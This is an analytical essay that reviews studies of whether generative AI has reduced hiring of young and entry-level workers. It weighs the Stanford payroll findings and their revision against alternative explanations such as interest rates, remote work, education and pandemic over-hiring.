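Suppose a firm has ten juniors and AI takes over the work of four, leaving enough for six. If AI also makes each junior 20% faster, five can do that work. Juniors are now more capable, so the firm might give them some of the seniors' work, enough to employ one more junior, for a total of six. The speedup reduces the number of juniors in this example because the firm needs a fixed amount of each task. It could increase the number if the firm can easily substitute one task for another. The model also holds the firm's output constant, so it leaves out the possibility that a more productive firm may win more business and hire again.

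The Harvard study is valuable because it compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, which the Stanford study cannot do. Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering about 281,000 US firms and 65 million workers. They searched nearly 200 million advertisements for AI-related keywords, then used a language model to pick out vacancies for people who would build generative AI into the firm's own work. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had at least one such vacancy. The 10,433 adopters made up under 4% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

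From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms, and it should have kept doing so if AI made no difference. From the first quarter of 2023 it fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years, and that trend did not change. The 9% gap remained when the economists compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm in the same quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally. The decline was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

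Like the Stanford group, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the decline came from reduced hiring. Adopters hired four fewer juniors per quarter than expected, while junior departures also fell, by about one. The paper calls the drop in hiring "about an 80 percent reduction", which is misleading because it divides four by the average for all firms, five junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much bigger and hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 25 percent of their own junior hiring.

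They also looked for the model's mechanisms in the text of 355,000 job advertisements from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, relative to other firms' advertisements, but not in those for senior jobs. The result for junior jobs is only marginally significant. They found no sign of senior tasks moving into junior jobs, the one mechanism in the model that would help beginners.

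The main worry is that adopters are unusual firms. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and 24% of them are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms. The economists adjust for trends in each broad industry, and they found no sign that adopters react more strongly to interest rates. Still, a firm that advertises for AI specialists in 2024 may differ from others in its industry in ways that industry codes don't capture. The measure also misses firms whose staff use ChatGPT but that hired no one to install it, which would tend to make the estimated effect too small.

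Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first such vacancy. By a rough count, 500 of the 10,433 adopters had adopted AI when junior employment across the group began to fall early that year. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers saw ChatGPT, expected to need fewer juniors and stopped hiring early to avoid layoffs later. They say they can't test this directly.

The idea that many firms cut back in anticipation also fits poorly with another of their results. When they line firms up by the date of each firm's first AI vacancy, junior employment is flat for the two years before that date, starts to fall about two quarters after it and is 8% lower after two years. This is good evidence that adoption reduces junior employment, but if many firms had cut back early, some of the fall should have come before the vacancy.

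Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, also found that job advertisements for juniors in exposed occupations fell much more than those for seniors after ChatGPT's release. In their data, however, the gap opened in 2021 and 2022, during the recovery from the pandemic, with no break when ChatGPT appeared. They attribute it to differences in remote work. A gap between juniors and seniors since 2022 is therefore not by itself evidence that AI is the cause. This weakens comparisons of occupations, like the Stanford study's, more than a comparison of AI adopters with other firms.

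### What employers ask for in advertisements

Other evidence from job advertisements is consistent with employers reorganising work around AI, though not always at beginners' expense. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) scored individual advertisements by how much of the work AI could speed up, and found that the average score has declined. About 52% of the decline from the third quarter of 2023 onwards came from employers shifting their hiring between occupations, industries and levels of seniority, and 39% came from changes to the tasks within the same kind of job. The paper concluded that AI does not simply shift demand towards more senior or more junior jobs. An employer may keep a junior post but change its tasks, which a headcount would not show.

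Employers have also been asking for more experience. In *How AI and 'experience creep' are making it harder for new graduates*, a Fortune article mainly about technology jobs, Zillman (2026) reported figures from the job site Indeed. Between mid-2022 and mid-2025, the share of postings open to people with two to four years' experience fell from 46% to 40%, and the share asking for at least five years rose from 37% to 42%. Laura Ullrich, Indeed's director of economic research, calls this "experience creep". She thinks part of it is ordinary bargaining power, since employers can get experienced people for junior posts when plenty of them are looking for work.

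Ullrich also distinguishes two meanings of "because of AI". Companies may need fewer juniors because software does the work, or they may be spending so much on AI equipment that they have less left for wages. Zillman writes that evidence for the second is growing, while Ullrich says only that the two are hard to separate. Either would make AI a cause of weaker hiring, but only the first would make beginners' skills obsolete. If spending on data centres is the cause, hiring could recover when construction slows. But that effect should be greatest at the technology companies building them, and the Stanford gap is nearly as large without those companies.

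## The case that other causes explain most of the gap

Several other changes affected American office work around 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, technology firms ended a hiring spree, remote work continued after the pandemic, and students whose education the pandemic had disrupted began to graduate. AI-exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, so any of these changes could have reduced their entry-level hiring even without AI.

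In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues test several of these explanations with a regression across about 600 occupations. They measure how much employment of 22 to 25 year olds changed in each occupation, in percentage terms, from November 2022 to June 2026, and compare the most exposed quintile with the least exposed. They then add controls to compare occupations that are alike in some other respect, such as the share of workers with degrees. If a control shrinks the gap a lot, that factor may explain part of it.

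| Control added | Gap in percentage points, firms in the data since 2018 | Gap in percentage points, firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9* | −19.3* |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8* | −17.4* |
| Remote work offered in job advertisements | −15.2* | −18.5* |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3* | −17.1* |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
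| Interest rates, remote work in advertisements and college share together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5% level. The researchers prefer the sample that goes back to 2018 because it shows what was happening before the pandemic.

### Interest rates

The best-known argument for interest rates as a cause of the gap comes from two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, a guest essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Google sells AI and would presumably prefer an explanation that doesn't blame it, but much of the argument depends on dates that anyone can check.

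In March 2022, the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years. In a data set of 238 million American job advertisements, vacancies in the quintile most exposed to AI peaked that March and April, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. On this account, young workers' employment began to fall only in late 2022 because a hiring freeze takes months to reduce headcounts, as people leave and nobody replaces them.

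The Google economists also doubt that companies could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. Other companies could build ChatGPT's model into their own software only from March of that year, and the business version with security guarantees didn't come out until August. High interest rates were already affecting companies by then. About 38% of workers in the quintile most exposed to AI, but under 2% in the least exposed quintile, are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which the economists consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

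Both sides rely on a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and two colleagues of how monetary policy affects different workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that people with easily automated tasks suffer more when interest rates rise. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the study's occupation-level data in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) and found that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and has little work that a language model could do. Both readings can be right if the tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 were not the ones language models are good at.

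Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates moves the estimate from −17.9 to −17.8 points. This small change does not rule out interest rates as a cause, because the control is crude. Zens and colleagues estimated the sensitivity from rate changes before 2020. Their measure mainly reflects industries that make or build things, and it does not separate young workers from older ones. Expensive borrowing may have hurt start-ups and software firms in 2022 in ways the measure misses.

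A better argument against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening as rates levelled off and then fell, and was still growing in 2026. Rates probably contributed to the hiring slump of 2022, but they explain the later widening poorly.

### Few hires and few dismissals

A broader explanation is the low-hire, low-fire labor market. In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argue that such a market is hardest on people looking for a first job, because they depend on new openings. The share of newly graduated Americans with a job has fallen by 3.2 percentage points since April 2023.

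Other writers point out that the job market has weakened well beyond AI-exposed work. The economist Guy Berger notes that it has worsened for young people of all education levels, and in *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both* (2026), he dates the start of the decline in hiring to early 2022. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) cites weak seasonal hiring of teenagers the previous summer in sectors that AI hardly affects.

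A general hiring freeze can also look like a loss of young workers alone. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody for one year. A year later, the 25-year-olds have turned 26 and no new 22-year-olds have arrived, so the 22 to 25 band has shrunk by a quarter. The older bands are the same size as before, because as many workers aged into each band as aged out. Stable employment among older workers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that employers have kept hiring them.

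This is a good objection to comparing young programmers with older ones, but it is much weaker against the study's headline figure, which compares people of the same age. Workers in less-exposed occupations also leave the youngest age group when they turn 26, yet employment of young workers in those occupations grew, so a general hiring freeze cannot be the whole explanation.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, goes further than the St. Louis economists. An interview with him is headlined *Apollo chief economist says there's 'zero evidence' AI is killing jobs* (Burleigh, 2026). In *Where Is the AI Jobs Crisis?* (2026), he argues that a crisis would show up as collapsing job openings and climbing unemployment. That is a reasonable test for mass job losses, but the Stanford researchers don't claim there have been any. If employers hire fewer junior programmers and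 more nursing assistants, youth unemployment may hardly change.

Slok (2026) had also written in April, in *Busting the AI Youth Unemployment Myth*, that there was no sign that recent graduates were having a harder time finding jobs than other groups. That is hard to reconcile with New York Fed figures showing graduate unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years.

In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens relate young people's employment to five factors that vary by state and month. The fall in job openings matters most, but growing demand for AI skills accounts for about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds since April 2023. Fast Company Middle East reported that scarce openings contributed 2.9 percentage points to the rise and AI contributed 1.1.

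For recent graduates, the two effects are closer in size. Their unemployment rate rose by 1.98 points, and the model attributes 2.20 points to fewer openings and 1.68 to AI-related openings, partly offset by other factors. The model estimates that one of these, the contraction of manufacturing, lowered graduate unemployment by 1.60 points. It is hard to see how it could have done so, so the individual estimates deserve some suspicion.

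The AI factor also measures only part of AI's possible effect, because it counts advertisements that ask for AI skills. It can capture a shift in the skills employers want from beginners, but not the use of software to do beginners' work. An employer that uses AI to manage with fewer juniors would advertise fewer jobs, and the model would count that as a decline in general demand. The St. Louis figures could therefore understate AI's part by attributing some of it to the business cycle.

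### Technology over-hiring and the pandemic boom

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 before falling sharply. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) lists this correction among the forces that could explain the weakness in exposed jobs. The paper also suggests a change in tax law, though only as a hypothesis. From 2022, American firms had to deduct research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Under the old rule, a company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers owed no tax on profits. Under the new rule, it could deduct at most a fifth of the salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000 that it had already spent.

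Brynjolfsson and colleagues rule out the narrow version of the argument, that either programmers or technology companies alone produce most of the gap. When they drop all computer occupations, the estimate for young workers hardly changes. When they instead drop firms in the information sector and in computer systems design, it shrinks only slightly.

But companies in other industries also hired office staff during the pandemic, and excluding one industry does not test whether they hired too many. The history of the gap before ChatGPT is more informative.

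Frank and colleagues track unemployment risk using unemployment insurance claims for 22 broad occupation groups up to October 2025. People in occupations exposed to AI normally claim much less often than people in jobs such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and the risk of unemployment in the most exposed groups levelled off after ChatGPT's release. The shrinking advantage also tracks the Federal Reserve's interest rate closely. Once the researchers account for the interest rate, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's launch explains almost nothing more.

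These records largely miss the people the Stanford study is about, because they cover workers of all ages and new graduates often cannot claim. The researchers therefore also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the market was poor for graduates overall and not just in exposed work. Three of the five researchers list an affiliation with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs.

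The August revision accepts that exposed and less-exposed occupations were diverging before ChatGPT. Young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on their less-exposed peers between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when people who could work from a laptop were more likely to keep their jobs. They have since lost about 30 points. The revision counts 13 of those points as a reversal of the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, leaving exposed workers 17 points below their pre-pandemic position relative to their peers, so a return to normal can't explain all of it.

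That is a strong reply, but the same numbers also pose a problem for the AI explanation. The gap widened by 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or about 0.45 points a month, and by 17 points from then until June 2026, or about 0.40 points a month. On average, it widened no faster after ChatGPT appeared than before.

The gap may have had different causes in the two periods. In the first, restaurants, shops and builders were rehiring after lockdown, so office employment fell relative to theirs without any office worker losing a job. That kind of recovery ends, so something else must have kept the gap growing. Earlier over-hiring could be the cause, since a firm that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 may still employ them at 28 and need few new workers, although that surplus should be shrinking by now.

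The Stanford researchers' own firm-level results also suggest that the cause changed partway through the period, because the decline becomes notable only in 2024. On this basis, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal of SIEPR, a separate Stanford institute, find it plausible in *What is really happening to jobs?* that other factors drove the fall in hiring around 2022, when AI could do little, and that AI had become a more credible cause by 2024. This seems the most sensible reading of the timing, although the firm-level estimates have since proved sensitive to how the researchers prepare the data.

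### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work made beginners less attractive to hire, and that researchers have mistaken the result for an effect of AI. An experienced accountant can work from home without much help, but a new one has more questions, and a remote manager finds it harder to answer them or notice mistakes.

The two economists express the idea in a small model of a firm that recruits juniors and seniors:

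junior share of hires = 1 / (1 + k × V_S / V_J)

V_S and V_J are what one more senior and one more junior are worth to the firm over time, and k is how quickly recruiting costs rise for juniors relative to seniors. A junior's worth has two parts: what the junior produces now, minus wages and the senior time spent on supervision, and the chance of becoming a senior. Remote work lowers the first because supervision takes more senior time, and the second because juniors learn more slowly. If k is 1 and a junior is worth half as much as a senior, a third of hires are juniors. If remote work cuts the junior's worth to 40% of the senior's, the share falls to 29%.

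Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be more exposed to remote work, which makes it hard for studies to separate the effects of the two. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 offered remote work. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians are near the bottom.

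They then used 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. AI exposure and remote work looked equally damaging when analysed separately. On either measure, moving from one standard deviation below the average occupation to one above was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both were included in the same regression, the remote-work effect stayed about the same, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

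The economists also compared firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, and found that those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors. They had no equivalent measure of which firms adopted AI, so they could not test its effect in the same way.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's remote-work measure and got a very different result, with their gap shrinking only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also found a gap among workers whose jobs cannot be done from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, where difficulties with remote supervision can hardly explain it. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as payroll data allowed, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

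The disagreement probably comes from the data more than the method. One difference is how the studies define junior workers. The Stanford researchers use age, while Lambert and Schindler use a seniority rating that the data company Revelio Labs derives from job titles and work histories. A 25-year-old with three years' experience may count as young in the Stanford payroll data but not as junior in Revelio's résumé data. If remote employers replaced new graduates with people only slightly older, the résumé data would show a larger change than the payroll data.

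The groups of workers also differ. Much of the Stanford gap comes from growth in manual and service jobs, whose workers are less likely to keep a LinkedIn profile. Revelio supplies weights to correct for uneven coverage, but Lambert and Schindler's occupation-level analysis of new hires uses unweighted counts.

When a regression includes two closely related measures, the more accurate one tends to show the stronger effect. The remote-work measure may have this advantage because it records what employers offered, while the AI measure is a guess about what a model could do. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and concluded that the AI ratings would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result. This supports their case, but the simulation covers only random error, and ratings can be wrong in other ways.

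The remote-work and AI explanations may also be connected. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay in his newsletter Forked Lightning, the Harvard economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate pieces and put routine office tasks into a form a machine could read. Once a manager is used to sending a junior a written request and getting a file back, sending the request to a language model instead is a small step. In that case, both remote work and AI would have contributed to the gap, and no regression could neatly separate their effects.

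Lambert and Schindler say that their findings cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and do not rule out strong effects of AI. They show that effects of remote work can be mistaken for effects of AI exposure, but the payroll data give little sign that remote work accounts for most of the Stanford gap.

### Education

Controlling for education weakens the result most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates reduces the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points, which is significant only at the 10% level. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, which is not significant. In the fourth quintile, which the headline 19% figure also includes, the education control alone reduces the gap from a significant 14.5 points to an insignificant 6.5.

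One possible cause is remote learning during the pandemic. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 16 to 19 in mid-2020, and spent part of school or college learning online. If these graduates started work less prepared, employers may have hired fewer of them for every kind of graduate job, including jobs that AI barely affects. Because AI-exposed occupations employ many graduates, the drop in hiring would look like an effect of AI. Education would then be a confounder, a separate cause correlated with AI exposure. The estimate that controls for education would be the better one, and the gap left for AI to explain would be at most half as large.

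Frank and colleagues favour a version of this explanation. They think the estimate would shrink if the market for new graduates had weakened across the board. The quality of graduates' schooling need not have much to do with it. A surplus of graduates or a slump in professional services would produce the same pattern.

The Stanford researchers suggest a second interpretation, in which education is part of how AI affects employment. If AI replaces codified knowledge, it may be able to replace beginners in occupations with many graduates, whatever score GPT-4 gave those occupations' tasks. The college shares come from a 2017 survey, so AI cannot have changed them, but they may still measure exposure to AI. If they do, controlling for them is like estimating how much height helps basketball players by comparing only players with the same shoe size. Those players would differ much less in height,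 so height would seem to matter less than it does.

If that is right, the better estimate is the one without the control, 18 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that this figure and the 9 points estimated with the control bracket a range. That fairly presents the choice between the two interpretations, but the true effect of AI could still be outside the range. A third factor might account for part of the remaining 9 points, and in the sample of firms observed since 2021 the lower figure is only 6.

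The 8-point fall estimated with all three controls is not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original 17.9-point fall. Its standard error is 5.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. The estimate is imprecise because the data contain few useful comparisons. No occupation in the least exposed quintile has a college share above 35%, so there are no barely exposed graduate professions to compare with software development, and the regression has to extrapolate what one would have looked like.

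Separating graduate from non-graduate occupations provides some evidence for each side. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has declined generally, and not much more in those more exposed to AI. This supports the explanation that the job market for graduates is poor, but nearly all of these occupations are at least moderately exposed, so a large difference between them would be hard to detect.

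In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, those most exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, and similar differences appear among workers up to age 30. Pandemic schooling or a surplus of graduates would not obviously explain this pattern. But the exposed occupations in this group include clerks and bank tellers, and employers were replacing some of these workers with older kinds of software long before 2022.

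The researchers also point to their finding that losses among the young are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, which an explanation based on education would not predict. The point is useful, but the regression behind it does not control for college share. Occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude may also employ many graduates, and until the researchers add the control, nobody can tell how much of the result would remain.

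Frank and colleagues tested more directly whether AI has devalued what colleges teach. They compared the learning objectives in 3 million course syllabuses with the tasks that language models can do, and matched the results to graduates' first jobs. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses overlapped more with those tasks found jobs slightly faster and earned slightly more. They should have done worse if AI had made their knowledge redundant.

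The effects are tiny, however, and the syllabuses stop in 2017. Students also choose their courses, so more able students may have chosen the more exposed subjects. In the same data, the extra pay for a more exposed first job fell by about 70% after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if AI were reducing demand for that work. The evidence against education as a channel for AI is therefore suggestive at best.

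There is not yet good reason to treat either estimate as the correct one. The education result means that a weak job market for graduates could explain a large part of the gap, and the payroll data cannot show whether AI helped weaken that market.

### NPR's economists on recent graduates

Six days after the revision came out, the American public broadcaster NPR put the question to three economists in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The piece begins with graduates such as Irene Chang, an engineer who had sent about 450 applications since the previous September without getting an offer. It reports that 5.7% of recent graduates were unemployed in June, compared with 4.1% of all workers. In a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Many of them may be right, but rejected applicants rarely learn why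 an employer hired fewer people.

EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* points out that the unemployment rate counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. The rate can therefore rise or fall because people start or stop looking.

Brynjolfsson told NPR, "AI is not the whole story, but it's part of the story." He also acknowledged that junior roles are often the first to go when companies cut back for any reason. NPR reported the study's November 2025 figure, a 16% relative decline, and did not mention the new figure of 19%.

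Deming said that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release and that the cause looked "more like remote work". He said remote work makes beginners harder to train and lets employers choose experienced people from all over the country. A graduate in Atlanta who applies for a remote job now competes with someone in Denver who has five years' experience.

Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago argued that if AI were replacing beginners, the companies that use it most should be hiring fewer of them. He said those companies "are hiring more than anyone else," citing a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the finance company Ramp and Revelio Labs. In that study, entry-level headcount at the firms making the largest AI investments grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted AI.

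The Ramp data are evidence against the simplest story, that companies buy AI and stop recruiting. They are weaker evidence about how AI affects hiring, because companies that can afford large AI subscriptions are often growing anyway and might have hired even more beginners without them. Ramp's customers also lean towards technology firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger found the opposite among firms that advertised for AI specialists, so the result seems to depend on what counts as adopting AI.

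The three disagree less about the future. In July, they all signed an open letter warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did and might displace workers on a large scale.

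## What other data show about young workers

The gap comes from data on the clients of a single payroll company and may be larger or smaller in the country as a whole, though both sides of the argument over its causes mostly take it for granted. In the August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their figures with government surveys, which support the direction of their result much better than its size.

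### ADP's clients and the country

The ADP sample leans towards large firms that have stayed in business, and a larger share of its workers are in AI-exposed occupations than in the national surveys. In 2022, 34% of the sample's workers aged 22 to 25 worked in professional, information and financial services, compared with 22% nationally. Education, health care and public administration together employed 16% of the sample's young workers, compared with 24% nationally.

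Having too many exposed workers does not by itself exaggerate the gap, because the study compares growth rates. The figures would mislead if exposed young workers did worse at ADP's long-standing clients than at other employers, which is quite possible. Americans have been applying to start businesses at a much higher rate than before the pandemic, and very small firms are nearly absent from the sample. If graduates who would once have joined a bank now join a start-up with eight employees, their jobs disappear from the sample but not from the economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this kind of reallocation a particular concern. (They also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ fewer and more senior people, which would point the other way.)

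The researchers find similar trends when they include firms that join or leave the records partway through, but this is only partly reassuring. Employment in that wider sample fell 3.7% between November 2022 and June 2026 while national payrolls grew 3.1%, probably because a client that switches payroll providers looks the same in the records as one that closes. Start-ups that have never used ADP are missing from both samples.

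ADP supplied the data and is a corporate affiliate of the researchers' lab. According to the paper's funding statement, it also sponsors a research project unrelated to the paper. ADP can check the paper for confidential information, but none of these terms let it change the conclusions. It is hard to see what a payroll company would gain from a bleak result beyond attention for its data.

The restricted access matters more, because ADP decides who sees the firm-level records needed to check the adjustment for shocks to each firm. Researchers can check the main patterns with the published occupation-level results and the code that the authors share on request.

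### The American Community Survey

The monthly household survey is too small to be conclusive. It includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, and its estimates for such groups often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next. The researchers therefore use the American Community Survey, a larger annual Census Bureau survey, to examine how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed between 2022 and 2024.

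In the ADP sample, employment in the most exposed quintile grew 13.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed. In the national survey, the difference was −2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1, so there may have been no gap. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, to match the ADP sample, barely changes the estimate.

The disagreement is much larger in some industries than in others. In the table, a negative number means that employment grew less among the most exposed young workers than among the least exposed.

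| Sector | Gap in ADP, points | Gap in national survey, points | 95% interval for the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | −14.2 to +4.3 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | −14.1 to +11.1 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |
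| Goods-producing industries | −3.7 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |

The close match in professional, information and financial services is partly luck, because the survey's interval is wide. But one part of that estimate is fairly precise, the fall in employment among the most exposed young workers. It was 8% in the national survey, with an interval from 4% to 12%, and 6% in the ADP sample. This is good evidence that the decline among young office workers in these industries is real, and firms' choice of payroll provider can't explain it.

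In education, health and public administration, the two sources differ even on which group did better. Most of the difference is in the least exposed workers, such as cleaners and health aides, whose numbers grew by 15% in the ADP sample and fell by 12% in the survey. The number of young workers in the most exposed jobs grew in both, by 7% in the ADP sample and 13% in the survey.

Some of this may come from how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Each respondent represents a certain number of people, and the bureau changed those numbers substantially in 2024 after improving its estimates of international migration. The change seems to have most affected people who live in a home that someone else owns or rents. They make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed, so the new weights could make employment in the least exposed jobs look weaker than it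 was.

The bureau advises against comparing population totals across these years, as a comparison of employment growth does. As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count respondents instead. The national gap then grows from 2.2 to 4.7 points. In education, health and public administration, the least exposed group's 12% loss becomes a 5% gain, and the gap in favour of exposed workers shrinks from 24.5 to 11.2 points, though it still has the opposite sign from the gap in ADP's data.

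The different mix of industries doesn't explain much either. On a rough calculation, weighting each sector's gap in the ADP data by the sector's share of the national survey reduces the overall gap by only about two points. When the researchers restrict the survey to full-time employees and ignore its weights, about nine of the original eleven points of difference remain.

The 19% is therefore best read as a figure for ADP's clients. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the size of the divergence "appears specific to the ADP sample" and warn against applying it to the whole economy. This is one of the revision's most important qualifications, and some reports left it out. However, the survey comparison stops in 2024, and the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles in the ADP data had grown to about 20 points by mid-2026.

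### Why cleaner data weakened the original estimate

The firm-adjusted regression that produced the original 13% figure has held up less well than the simple headcounts. An appendix to the revision compares the regression's estimates, in log points, before and after the researchers improved their data.

| Version | Most exposed quintile | Fourth quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
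| Current data, same rules about which firms to include | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| Current data, looser rules | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

The researchers do not report how much of the change came from the better matching of job codes, the filled-in job titles or the eleven extra months of data. They could find out by rerunning the analysis on the old months with one revision at a time. The extra months probably did not cause the change, because the simple gap widened during them.

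Small numbers probably make this regression fragile. It compares the other quintiles with the least exposed quintile at the same firm, which has only 6.4% of the sample's jobs. If young workers were spread evenly across occupations, a firm with 500 employees would have two or three young workers in that quintile. Correcting a code or recovering a job title can move one of them to a different quintile, which would change the firm's baseline by a third or a half. Such moves matter much less in the simple headcounts, which pool all the firms.

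The original rules don't prevent this. To be included, a firm needs at least ten young workers every month, but only 100 worker-months in each exposure quintile, an average of about one and a half people over the five and a half years of data. Firms with no young workers in the least exposed jobs drop out, which probably removes many of the software companies people have in mind when they talk about AI and junior jobs.

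The new results do not refute the old one, because a p-value of 0.26 implies a confidence interval from roughly −15 to +4 log points, which includes the original −11.7. The finding of a decline has held up better for the fourth quintile than for the fifth. This is slight evidence against the AI explanation, because if exposure to AI caused the decline, employment should have fallen more among programmers and customer service staff in the fifth quintile than in the occupations ranked below them. The difference between the two quintiles may be noise.

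### Hiring records at the Census Bureau

The best outside support for the Stanford result comes from government records independent of ADP. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which link employers to their workers. These records don't list occupations, so Tucker sorted combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI and followed workers aged 22 to 24.

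Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of these combinations fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. The decline came mainly from reduced hiring, as in the ADP sample. A few sectors dominate the most exposed group, but Tucker found the same association in most parts of the economy.

The 12% fall in Tucker's data confirms the direction of the 13% fall in ADP's, but Tucker's data group workers by industry and ADP's by occupation. A young accountant at a hospital counts as a health worker in Tucker's data and as an accountant in ADP's, while a cleaner at a software company counts as exposed to AI in Tucker's and unexposed in ADP's. Mixing occupations in this way would normally make a difference between them look smaller, so a 12% fall is quite large. It could also mean that something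 affected whole industries, regardless of what their workers did.

Tucker's evidence on timing is mixed. Hiring of young people fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries, but few employers could have started using the software that quickly. A stricter comparison also gives some evidence that employment, hiring and departures had begun to shift earlier, around the start of the pandemic. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons, and estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in employment by mid-2025. These factors don't seem to explain the sudden fall in hiring.

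The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, which Tucker attributes to a smaller base of young workers. Suppose an industry has 100 young workers and hires 25 a year. If its young workforce shrinks to 88 and it hires 22 a year, the rate is 25% again, even though three fewer people get jobs each year.

*The Bottom Rung*, a Policy Gradients essay on its author's own research, seems to contradict Tucker's comparison of local industries. It compares each industry with the same industry in other states. The oil business in Texas, for example, employs more programmers and marketers than the oil business in Oklahoma, so it is more exposed to AI. The more exposed local industries had made substantial gains. But an industry can grow while hiring fewer beginners, so the two results conflict only if the gains extend to people in their early twenties. Also, much of Tucker's contrast is between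 one industry and another, while the essay's method removes such differences. If an effect appears between industries but not within them, a shock to certain industries is a more likely explanation than AI.

### Unemployment

Most of the evidence that nothing unusual has happened comes from unemployment rates. SIEPR's mid-2026 brief reports that since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. This is strong evidence against mass job losses among office workers.

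These figures are much weaker evidence about beginners because they cover all ages, and people in their early twenties are a small part of the total. The household survey also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has spent a year looking for a first programming job is not in any exposure group.

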